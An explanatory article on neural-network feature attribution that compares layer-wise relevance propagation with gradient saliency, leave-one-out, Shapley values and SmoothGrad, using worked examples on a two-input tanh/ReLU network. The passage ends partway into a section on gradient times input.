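# Layer-wise relevance propagation and nonlinear activations, compared with gradient-based attribution

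## What a feature attribution is, and the small network used as an example

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to one chosen output. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. The output is usually the model's score for one answer, such as the class "boat". Attributions can help people catch a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of a prediction of "healthy", which may be based on relevant clinical information or on a feature that happens to correlate with health in one dataset.

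There are two large families of attribution methods for neural networks. Gradient-based methods start from derivatives, which measure how steeply the output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the value of the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that produced it. Every neural network of interest contains nonlinear functions, whose derivatives are needed for gradient-based methods but not for LRP. How much this difference matters depends on which nonlinear function the network uses and what one wants to know.

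### Neurons, layers and activation functions

A neural network consists of many small units, its neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together and then adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A weight sets how strongly an input affects the sum, and in which direction. The bias shifts the sum up or down regardless of the inputs. The result, z, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function f, the activation function, and outputs its activation, a = f(z). Training adjusts the weights and biases, and attribution begins after training ends. A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output.

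In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's raw score is the logit for its class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, find it more convenient to explain the logit than the probability, and they read the logit as evidence for or against the class. A good reason to prefer the logit is that the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the logit for "car" fell.

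The activation function f must be nonlinear. If it were a straight line, a network of any depth would reduce to a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). Four activation functions are enough for most of the comparison between the two families.

| Function | f(z) | Shape | Slope at z | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | flat at zero, then a straight line upwards | 0 below zero, 1 above | 0 |
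| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | an S between −1 and 1 | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0 |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | an S between 0 and 1 | f(z)·(1 − f(z)) | 0.5 |
| softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | a ReLU with a rounded corner | sigmoid(z) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |

ReLU and tanh output zero when a neuron's pre-activation is zero. So does GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Sigmoid and softplus instead output a positive number. This makes it awkward to divide an output among the inputs, because part of the output is there even when the inputs contribute nothing.

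### Linear models

Attribution is easy for a model with no activation functions and no bias. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. These contributions add up to the output, and setting a feature to zero removes only its own contribution.

A bias complicates this a little because it belongs to no feature. To handle it, Letzgus and colleagues choose a reference input x̃ at which the output is zero and rewrite the model as a sum of terms wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). The bias disappears from the formula, but the scores now depend on the reference. Take the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 at the input (4, 1), where the output is 8. The contributions are 6 and 2 relative to the reference (2, 0), but 12 and −4 relative to (0, 3), where the output is also zero. Both pairs add up to 8. So even a linear model has a single correct attribution only after someone has chosen a reference, or baseline. Without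 a bias, the natural choice is the all-zero input, which gives back the terms wᵢxᵢ.

For a nonlinear model, fixing the baseline is not enough to determine the attributions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) states that linear models have a canonical definition of attribution and that nonlinear functions require a new one. Several candidate definitions exist, and they give different attributions.

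### The example network

A network with two inputs is large enough to show the disagreement:

y = f(f(2·x₁) + f(0.5·x₂)), with x = (1, 1)

The network has two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). One receives x₁ with weight 2, and the other receives x₂ with weight 0.5. The output neuron adds their activations with weights of 1, and there are no biases. A real classifier would usually use this sum directly as the logit. Here the output neuron also applies f to the sum, so that each input passes through two nonlinear steps. The result, y, is the output to explain.

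When f is tanh, the hidden pre-activations of 2 and 0.5 give activations of tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(0.5) = 0.462. The first pre-activation is four times the second, but the first activation is only about twice the second because tanh(2) is already close to the upper limit of 1. The output neuron's pre-activation is 0.964 + 0.462 = 1.426, so y = tanh(1.426) = 0.891.

All the pre-activations are positive, so ReLU passes them through unchanged. The hidden activations are 2 and 0.5, and y = 2.5. The ReLU network computes y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ for all non-negative inputs, so it is linear in that region and the contributions are clearly 2 and 0.5.

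The tanh network has no such obvious answer. Its output neuron receives 0.964 through x₁ and 0.462 through x₂, a sum of 1.426, but tanh reduces this to 0.891, which is less than the first amount alone. Applying tanh to the two amounts separately gives 0.746 + 0.432 = 1.178, which is too much. The network's formula does not determine how to divide the reduction of 0.535 between the inputs, so an attribution method has to supply a rule.

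The tanh and ReLU versions of the network are easier cases than the sigmoid and softplus versions because they output 0 when both inputs are 0. With sigmoid, the two hidden neurons each output 0.5 when both inputs are 0, so y = sigmoid(1) = 0.731. At x = (1, 1) the output is 0.818, so the inputs account for a rise of only 0.087. With softplus, the output when both inputs are 0 is 1.609.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

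The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the slope of the output at the present point: the change in the output per unit of change in that input, for a very small change, with the other inputs held still. For a function inside a function, the chain rule multiplies the slopes along the way. In the example, x₁ affects y through a multiplication by 2, then the first hidden neuron, then the output neuron, so

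dy/dx₁ = f′(z₃) · 1 · f′(z₁) · 2

where z₁ = 2 is the hidden pre-activation, z₃ is the pre-activation of the output neuron, f′ is the slope of f, and the 1 is the weight between the two neurons. When an input can reach the output by several paths, the chain rule gives one such product for each path, and the derivative is their sum. For the ReLU network both slopes are 1 and the derivative is 2. For the tanh network the two slopes are small, because both neurons sit where tanh has begun to flatten.

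Raising x₁ in the tanh network from 1 to 1.1 increases y from 0.891 to 0.893. Raising x₂ by the same amount increases y to 0.899, which is more than three times the gain. On this measure x₂ is more important, even though x₁ has four times the weight and the larger activation.

That result correctly describes a change in the output, but the question may have been about the output's value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", whereas a decomposition of the output answers "what makes this image a car?".

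The two questions can have different answers even for a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. New money is better put into the second, which returns about ten times as much per dollar. But if an investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. The contributions depend on the amounts invested, while the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are the same for every investor. Only contributions can add up to the output, because they have the same units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tests attribution methods on problems from geoscience, notes that a contribution is in units of output,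 while a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input.

The same work gives a nonlinear example, sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the x₁ term contributes 0 to the output and the x₂ term contributes all of it. Sensitivity and decomposition therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders. The decomposition is easy to read off because each term depends on only one variable. However, one could object that cos(x₂) equals 1 when x₂ is zero, so the 1 should count as a constant, like a bias, and be attributed to neither input. Deciding between these readings again means choosing a baseline.

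Papers use "local" and "global" attribution inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the terms for linear models, calling the coefficient w the global attribution, since it holds for all inputs, and w·x the local one. "Sensitivity" and "decomposition" are less ambiguous terms. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still sorts methods by this distinction, with gradients under local sensitivity and LRP among the methods that split a prediction into additive contributions.

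### Leave-one-out

A third question is how the output would change without a given feature. Leave-one-out measures this by setting the feature to its baseline, running the network again and recording the drop in the output. It is an intervention on the input and needs no access to the network's weights or slopes. The table shows the results for the example network, with zero as the baseline.

| Input | y with tanh | Drop | y with ReLU | Drop |
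|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.891 | – | 2.5 | – |
| (0, 1), without x₁ | 0.432 | 0.459 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0), without x₂ | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0), without both | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 2.5 |

With tanh, leave-one-out attributes 0.46 to x₁ and 0.14 to x₂, whereas the small change of 0.1 ranked x₂ higher. Both measurements are correct. Small changes in x₁ hardly affect the network's output because x₁'s hidden neuron is almost saturated, but removing x₁ lowers that neuron's output from 0.964 to zero.

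The two drops add up to 0.604, well short of 0.891. While one input is present, it keeps the output neuron high on the curve, so removing the other lowers the output by less than it otherwise would. No pair of scores can match every row of the table, because one number per feature can't record how features interact. x₁ would need 0.459 and x₂ 0.145, but the two would also need to add up to 0.891. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the methods they compare, which include leave-one-out, integrated gradients and one form of LRP. These methods predict the effect of removing every possible set of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. When it does, as in the ReLU columns, all the methods agree.

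The interaction is easy to see in images. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the heatmap changed with the size, focusing on the main subject only when the squares were larger. The replacement value also matters, because the network may react to the grey square itself. Samek and colleagues mention a proposed remedy, filling the gap with plausible image content from a generative model.

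Another method is to average the effect of removing a feature over all the orders in which the features can be removed. In the tanh network, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.459 if it goes first and by 0.746 if it goes second, for an average of 0.603. The average for x₂ is 0.288, and the two scores now add up to 0.891. This average is called the Shapley value, and it was developed in game theory to divide a joint gain among players. Letzgus and colleagues explain that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms, including that the scores add up to the output and that a feature that never changes the output receives zero. However, the number of subsets to test doubles with every added feature, and they put the practical limit for most problems at 15 or 20 features. The image network VGG-16 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels. Exact Shapley values are infeasible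 to compute at that size, and even leave-one-out would need a forward pass for every pixel.

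## How relevance is passed backwards, and why the activation function drops out

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* for image classifiers whose output, f(x), measures the evidence for a class. The output is positive when the class is present, negative when it is absent, and zero when the classifier is undecided.

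### The backward pass

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, because it needs the activations. The output neuron then gets a relevance R equal to f(x), and any other output neurons get zero. From there, each neuron divides its relevance among the units that feed it. Let z_ij = a_i·w_ij be the term that unit i adds to the pre-activation of neuron j, where w_ij is the weight and a_i is the unit's activation (or the input value, in the first layer). Neuron j sends unit i the message

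R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

so a unit that supplied 30% of the pre-activation gets 30% of the relevance. A unit that feeds several neurons gets a message from each of them, and its own relevance is the sum:

R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-neuron network in which the third input feeds two hidden neurons, so its relevance is the sum of two messages. Once every unit in a layer has its relevance, the same two steps apply to the layer below, and the procedure ends at the pixels.

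In the example network with tanh, the output neuron starts with R = 0.891. Its pre-activation of 1.426 consists of 0.964 from the first hidden neuron and 0.462 from the second. The first message is (0.964/1.426)·0.891 = 0.602, and the second is (0.462/1.426)·0.891 = 0.289. Each hidden neuron has only one input, which supplies its entire pre-activation, so all of its relevance goes to that input, giving attributions of 0.602 for x₁ and 0.289 for x₂. LRP thus divides the reduction of 0.535 caused by the outer tanh between the inputs in proportion to their terms in the pre-activation.

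Messages can be negative. If a neuron has terms of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, it sends 3 to the first unit and −1 to the second. The negative message means that the second unit reduced the output.

The scores add up to the output because no step loses anything. Without a bias, the terms z_ij of a neuron add up to z_j, so its messages add up to R_j. Summing over a whole layer gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R(i←j) = Σ_j Σ_i R(i←j) = Σ_j R_j

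The middle step only changes the order of addition, from "by receiver" to "by sender". Every layer therefore has the same total relevance as the one above it, so each layer's total equals f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists this property, called conservation, as an axiom and notes that it implies completeness, meaning that the input scores sum to the output.

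### What the bias takes

With a bias, the terms from the inputs add up to z_j − b_j instead of z_j. The messages then add up to

R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j)

and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose that the output neuron of the tanh network has a bias of 0.5. Its pre-activation rises to 1.926 and the output to 0.958. The bias supplied 26% of the pre-activation, so it takes 0.249 of the relevance, leaving 0.480 for x₁ and 0.230 for x₂. The input scores now add up to 0.710, not 0.958.

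A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −0.5, the output is 0.729 but the input scores add up to 1.122, because the bias has a relevance of −0.393. Bach and colleagues describe this as the bias absorbing or injecting relevance. They also allow the bias's relevance to be redistributed to the inputs, and for a linear model they divide the bias equally among them. In the example with a bias of 0.5, this would add 0.124 to each score. That would correct the total, but it would also change the shares from 67.6% and 32.4% to about 63% and 37%, for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

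Many descriptions of LRP leave the bias out of the conservation equation to keep the notation simple. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states more precisely that LRP conserves relevance except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, restore the equality by treating each bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1 and its own relevance score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest using conservation to test an LRP program by setting all biases to zero and checking that the input relevances add up to the logit.

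### The epsilon rule

Dividing by z_j produces very large messages when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For example, a neuron with relevance 1 and terms of 5 and −4.9 has a pre-activation of 0.1, so its messages are 50 and −49. They sum to 1, as they should, but each is about fifty times the neuron's relevance in magnitude. If the terms cancel exactly, the formula is undefined.

Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j, so that the denominator moves away from zero:

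R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

This is the epsilon rule. The stabilizer absorbs relevance as a positive bias does. For a positive z_j, the fraction that reaches the inputs is 1 − (b_j + ε)/(z_j + ε), or z_j/(z_j + ε) without a bias. The table shows the effect on the neuron with terms of 5 and −4.9.

| ε | Messages | Sum | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and −49 | 1 | none |
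| 0.01 | 45.5 and −44.5 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25 and −24.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.55 and −4.45 | 0.09 | 91% |

The loss occurs at every layer and is largest for neurons with small pre-activations. With ε = 0.1 in the tanh example (and no bias), the output neuron passes on 93% of its relevance. The first hidden neuron, with a pre-activation of 2, passes on 95% of what it receives, but the second, with a pre-activation of 0.5, passes on only 83%. The final scores are 0.536 and 0.225, which add up to 85% of the output. Adding ε also changes their proportions, raising x₁'s share of the total from 67.6% to 70.4%.

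Losing more relevance may not make the attribution worse. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced the pixels of photographs with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. On ImageNet and MIT Places, the two image collections they used to compare stabilizers, the score fell faster with ε = 1 than with 0.01 or 100. This suggests that ε = 1 ranked the pixels better than 0.01 did, despite losing more relevance. The paper interprets large values of ε as smoothing out small contributions.

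### The identity rule

The message formula contains the terms z_ij and their sum z_j, which the neuron computes before applying the activation function f. Neither f nor its derivative appears in the formula.

To see why, it helps to split the neuron into two steps, a sum and then the activation function. The sum has many inputs, so conservation alone does not determine how to divide its relevance, and LRP has to supply the proportions. The second step, a = f(z), has one input and one output. All the relevance of the output has to go to that single input, or the total would change. This is the identity rule:

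R_z = R_a

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to every function that acts on one neuron at a time, and the 2025 comparison of language models does the same for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.

The chain rule, by contrast, multiplies the gradient at this step by the slope f′(z). For the first hidden neuron of the tanh network, the slope is 0.07, so the gradient shrinks by 93%.

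*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) quotes an early version of the rule for ReLU, which sends the backward signal down "ignoring the rectification operation". LRP still sends no relevance through neurons that ReLU has switched off. According to the same work, an inactive ReLU neuron has an activation of zero, so it contributes zero to every neuron above it and receives zero relevance. The activation function has therefore already affected the relevance by the time the identity rule applies.

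### The exact statement of the invariance

Bach and colleagues state the property for any neuron of the form

a_j = g( Σ_i h_ij(a_i) )

where h_ij turns each input into a term and g acts on the sum. In an ordinary neuron, h_ij multiplies by a weight and g is the activation function. The relevances of the inputs do not depend on the choice of g, on the condition that R_j stays fixed. The paper adds straight away that g does influence them through R_j. It determines the neuron's activation, and the activation determines how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

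A summary such as "LRP is invariant to the activation function" leaves out the condition and is false for a whole network, as exchanging tanh and ReLU in the example shows.

| Hidden neurons | Output neuron | y | R of x₁ | R of x₂ | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | tanh | 0.891 | 0.602 | 0.289 | 67.6% and 32.4% |
| tanh | ReLU | 1.426 | 0.964 | 0.462 | 67.6% and 32.4% |
| ReLU | tanh | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.197 | 80% and 20% |
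| ReLU | ReLU | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% and 20% |

Replacing the outer tanh with ReLU changes the amount to be divided from 0.891 to 1.426, and both scores grow by the same factor. Their shares stay the same because the output neuron still receives terms of 0.964 and 0.462. Holding that neuron's relevance at 0.891 would leave the scores unchanged, which is the invariance the paper describes.

Replacing the inner functions, however, can change the relevance shares. For the output neuron, these functions are part of h rather than g, because they determine the terms in its sum. With ReLU, the terms keep the 4 to 1 ratio of the hidden pre-activations, so the shares change to 80% and 20%.

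Changing one neuron's activation function also affects the relevance passed through other neurons in the same layer. If only the first hidden neuron changes from tanh to ReLU, the relevance of x₂ falls from 0.289 to 0.185, even though the second hidden neuron keeps the same input, weight and activation. The relevance falls because the second neuron's term of 0.462 is now part of a sum of 2.462. In a deep network, almost every activation function feeds into a later neuron, so changing it will usually change the attributions.

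In the table, the all-tanh network's LRP scores of 0.602 and 0.289 are nearly equal to its Shapley values of 0.603 and 0.288. This is a coincidence, and LRP is not a reliable quick way to compute Shapley values. For the network with ReLU inside and tanh outside, the LRP scores are 0.789 and 0.197, while the Shapley values are 0.744 and 0.242.

### Layers with several inputs

The general form with g and h covers more than weighted sums. Image networks often contain pooling layers, which reduce a group of neighbouring activations to one number. For non-negative activations, a family of pooling functions is the generalized mean:

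( (1/n) Σ_i a_i^p )^(1/p)

Here h raises each activation to the power p, and g averages the results and takes the root. The root drops out, just as tanh does, and each input receives relevance in proportion to a_i^p. For activations of 3 and 2, the shares are 60% and 40% when p = 1 (an ordinary average) and 98% and 2% when p = 10. As p grows, the mean approaches the maximum and the larger activation's share approaches 100%. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) treats max-pooling in this way, sending all the relevance to the most active neuron in the pool.

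Local renormalization, a layer in some older image networks, does not fit the form. It divides one neuron's activation by a quantity that depends on its neighbours:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

This layer has no obvious separate terms among which to divide the relevance. Binder and colleagues get them from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the layer by a linear function at the present activations. The coefficients of that function are partial derivatives, so LRP does need derivatives for this layer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the expansion identified the important pixels somewhat better than treating the layer as the identity. With the epsilon rule, the area under the falling score curve was 35.47 for the expansion and 37.10 for the identity, where lower is better. Softmax and the normalisation layers of transformers also mix several inputs, so they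 need their own rules.

### Functions with kinks and jumps

The message formula never uses f′, so the activation function does not need to be differentiable or even continuous. Suppose the output neuron in the example applies a step function, which is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 otherwise. With tanh in the hidden neurons, the output is 1 and the LRP scores are 0.676 and 0.324, but the derivative of the output with respect to both inputs is zero because a step function is flat on either side of its jump.

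Bach and colleagues tested LRP on a system with jumps of this kind, a "bag of words" classifier rather than a neural network. It describes an image by comparing many small patches with a list of typical patches, called prototypes. Each patch gave weight only to its four nearest prototypes, and the weight halved from one rank to the next. A tiny change to a patch can swap two ranks, which makes the weights jump. The classifier had learned to detect polygons in pictures that might also contain circles. Pixels near polygons received positive scores, those near circles received weakly negative ones, and those far from any shape scored near zero. The result is encouraging but informal, since they judged it from the heatmap. They also used LRP only for the lower steps and handled the top one with a Taylor expansion, which uses derivatives.

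Gibaru and Nyiri extend the theory to networks with quantized activations and to networks with a router that sends each input to one of several subnetworks. They also work through a small network in which one ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of exactly zero. The output is 6, but its derivative with respect to the first input is either −1 or 0, depending on the slope chosen for ReLU at zero. The relevance is unambiguous because the neuron's activation is zero, so the neuron receives no share of it.

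Yet the scores can still jump as the input moves past a corner. Suppose an output neuron with ReLU has terms of 5 and −4.99. Its output is 0.01, and the messages are 5 and −4.99. If the second term becomes −5.01, the output and both messages become zero, so a change of 0.01 in the output comes with a change of 5 in the first message. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this instability on VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the images. The heatmap of the proportional rule (the message formula without ε) changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. A stabilizer makes the jump smaller. With ε = 0.1, the first message is only 0.45 before it drops to zero.

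The step function also raises a more basic doubt about what LRP's scores measure. In that network, the output is 1 as long as either input is positive, so at x = (1, 1) the inputs have the same role. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, removing both gives 0, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. LRP nevertheless gives x₁ twice the score of x₂, because its term was twice as large before the step function removed that difference. The identity rule makes it possible to compute an attribution here, but the 68% and 32% describe the inputs' shares of the sum inside the neuron, not their effects on its output.

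### Why the paper argues from tanh and ReLU

The formula can be computed with any activation function, but Bach and colleagues limit their claim about its meaning to functions that, like tanh and ReLU, are monotonically increasing and satisfy f(0) = 0. They say that for such functions the terms z_ij are still a sensible measure of each input's relative contribution. They do not prove this, but the effect of the two properties is clear.

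When f(0) = 0, the activation is zero without the terms that sum to z, so it is reasonable to divide all of it among them. A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 at z = 0, and the identity rule would attribute that 0.5 to the inputs too.

Monotonicity ensures that a positive term never lowers the activation. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, satisfies f(0) = 0 but isn't monotonic, because it dips below zero for negative z before it levels off. Take a GELU neuron with terms of −1.5 and 0.5. Its pre-activation is −1 and its activation is −0.159. If this activation is also the relevance, the messages are −0.238 and +0.079. Without the second term, the activation would be GELU(−1.5) = −0.100. The second term therefore lowers the activation by 0.058, yet LRP gives it a positive score. The error is small here because GELU never falls below −0.17, though a large outgoing weight could magnify it.

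The two properties together do not guarantee a good attribution. The step function has both if its value at zero is set to 0, but its output is not proportional to the sum. Tanh also loses this proportionality once it saturates.

### Many solutions to the same constraints

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints. A neuron's relevance must equal both the sum of the messages it receives from above and the sum of those it sends below. Any method that meets these constraints counts as LRP, and the message formula is one example.

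The paper uses a linear model to show that conservation alone is too weak a constraint. Suppose the output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For terms of 3 and −1, whose sum is 2, this gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The scores still sum to 2, but the second input now counts as evidence for the class even though it lowered the output. The proportional rule, which keeps the signs, gives 3 and −1. The paper also considers a further constraint for neurons with positive relevance: among positive terms, a larger one should never receive a smaller message. But this doesn't determine the exact amounts, and even an equal division satisfies it.

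Binder and colleagues write the common structure as R(i←j) = v_ij·R_j, where the fractions v_ij add up to 1 for each neuron j. Any such fractions conserve relevance. If they depend only on the neuron's inputs and weights, they are also invariant to its activation function in the sense above. Splitting the tanh network's output equally, with 0.445 to each input, would be as invariant as the proportional rule, so the invariance is not a reason to prefer one LRP rule over another.

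Gibaru and Nyiri compare relevance to an electric current, where the amount entering each junction must equal the amount leaving it. Many flows satisfy this condition, but they prove that choosing a reference makes the flow unique. A reference assigns each connection a number, and these numbers set the proportions at every neuron. Using the signed terms z_ij as the reference gives the proportional rule of 2015, and other references give other known rules, such as those that favour positive contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri state explicitly that their theorem does not establish which reference is correct or guarantee that the result is faithful to the model.

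In practice, people choose rules based on the type of layer and the results. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* lists several rules that share the conservation principle but differ in how sparse their heatmaps are and how much negative evidence they show. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, conclude that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) asks researchers to justify the rule they use for each layer. This is reasonable because two people who use different rules can publish different numbers as "the LRP attribution" of the same output.

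## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear classifier, in which pixels with larger weights matter more. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

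S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the derivative with respect to one pixel value and serves as that pixel's weight. This first-order Taylor expansion is reliable only for images close to I₀.

### The slope at every neuron

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass. Write G for the derivative of the explained output with respect to some quantity inside the network. The pass starts with G = 1 at the output and repeats two steps in every layer:

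G(z_j) = f′(z_j) · G(a_j)

G(a_i) = Σ_j w_ij · G(z_j)

Backpropagation through a layer first multiplies the gradient by the slope of the activation function, then by the weights of the weighted sum. LRP differs at the first step, where the identity rule passes relevance through the activation function unchanged.

The table follows the gradient through the tanh network from the earlier sections, y = tanh(tanh(2·x₁) + tanh(0.5·x₂)) at x = (1, 1).

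| Step | Towards x₁ | Towards x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the output neuron, 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Weight into the output neuron, 1 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Slope of the hidden neuron, 0.071 or 0.786 | 0.015 | 0.162 |
| Weight on the input, 2 or 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

x₁ has four times the weight of x₂, but its hidden neuron has less than a tenth of the slope, so its derivative ends up smaller.

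Each path through ten layers contributes to the gradient the product of its weights and its ten activation slopes. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so ten sigmoid neurons in a row shrink this product by a factor of at least a million, unless large weights make up for it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 or 0, so a path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and nothing if any of them is inactive.

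To turn the derivatives into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues take their absolute values and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it gave clearer maps on ImageNet. Their explanation is that the sign depends on the background. For example, brightening a ball's pixels makes a white ball stand out more on a dark background but makes a dark ball stand out less on a bright one. The sign is informative in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are always white.

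These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues converted them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with a network trained only on image labels. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had more detailed supervision.

### Saturated and inactive neurons

A zero derivative does not mean that an input had no effect. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a two-input network whose output stops rising once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. One network with this behaviour is

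y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 1), the ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of −1 and a slope of zero, so the derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero. Gradient saliency therefore assigns zero to both inputs, even though they raised the output.

Leave-one-out fails here too, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. LRP with the epsilon rule also fails, because it assigns all the relevance to the output neuron's bias.

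An inactive neuron can also matter because it was active before the inputs changed. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box*, changing both inputs from 0 to −1 switches off a ReLU neuron that had an activation of 2. This lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet both derivatives are again zero. The paper also points out that recurrent networks, which process sequences, often use sigmoid or tanh for the gates that control their memory. A gate that is almost fully open or shut has a slope near zero, although its position may determine the output.

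### Gradients that change too quickly

Even a large derivative can be uninformative if it changes greatly when the input barely changes. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph by so little that the first and last versions looked the same. The network classified every version in between correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, explain how depth can produce such fluctuations in ReLU networks. The gradient is a sum over the paths on which every neuron is active. Two typical inputs each activate half the neurons in a layer, but only a quarter of the neurons are active for both. The share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other therefore halves with every layer. For a plain network with random initial weights, the correlation between the two gradients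 is

1/2^L

where L is the number of layers. After ten layers it is about 0.001.

They also plotted the gradient of networks with one input and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, are more resistant to this effect. With suitable scaling, the correlation between gradients falls roughly as 1/√L for L layers, and the gradient of a 50-layer residual network still had visible structure.

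This analysis covers only networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It shows that depth alone can make gradients noisy, but not how much of the noise in a trained classifier comes from depth. Smilkov and colleagues also consider the possibility that noisy maps are accurate and the network does rely on pixels scattered across the image.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, assumes that most of the noise is meaningless. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, and averages over n such copies:

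SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

where M is the gradient map. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye, on 200 images, because they had no correct answer to compare them with. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds the objection that the random noise pushes some pixels outside their valid range, which introduces a new error.

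SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the network above, the noise would have to lower x₁ + x₂ from 2 to below 1 before any derivative became non-zero. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the noise is 10%, that drop is seven standard deviations.

### Gradient times input

Gradient times input extends the linear model's contributions, weight times value, to nonlinear networks by using the derivative in place of the weight:

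attribution of x_i = x_i · ∂y/∂x_i

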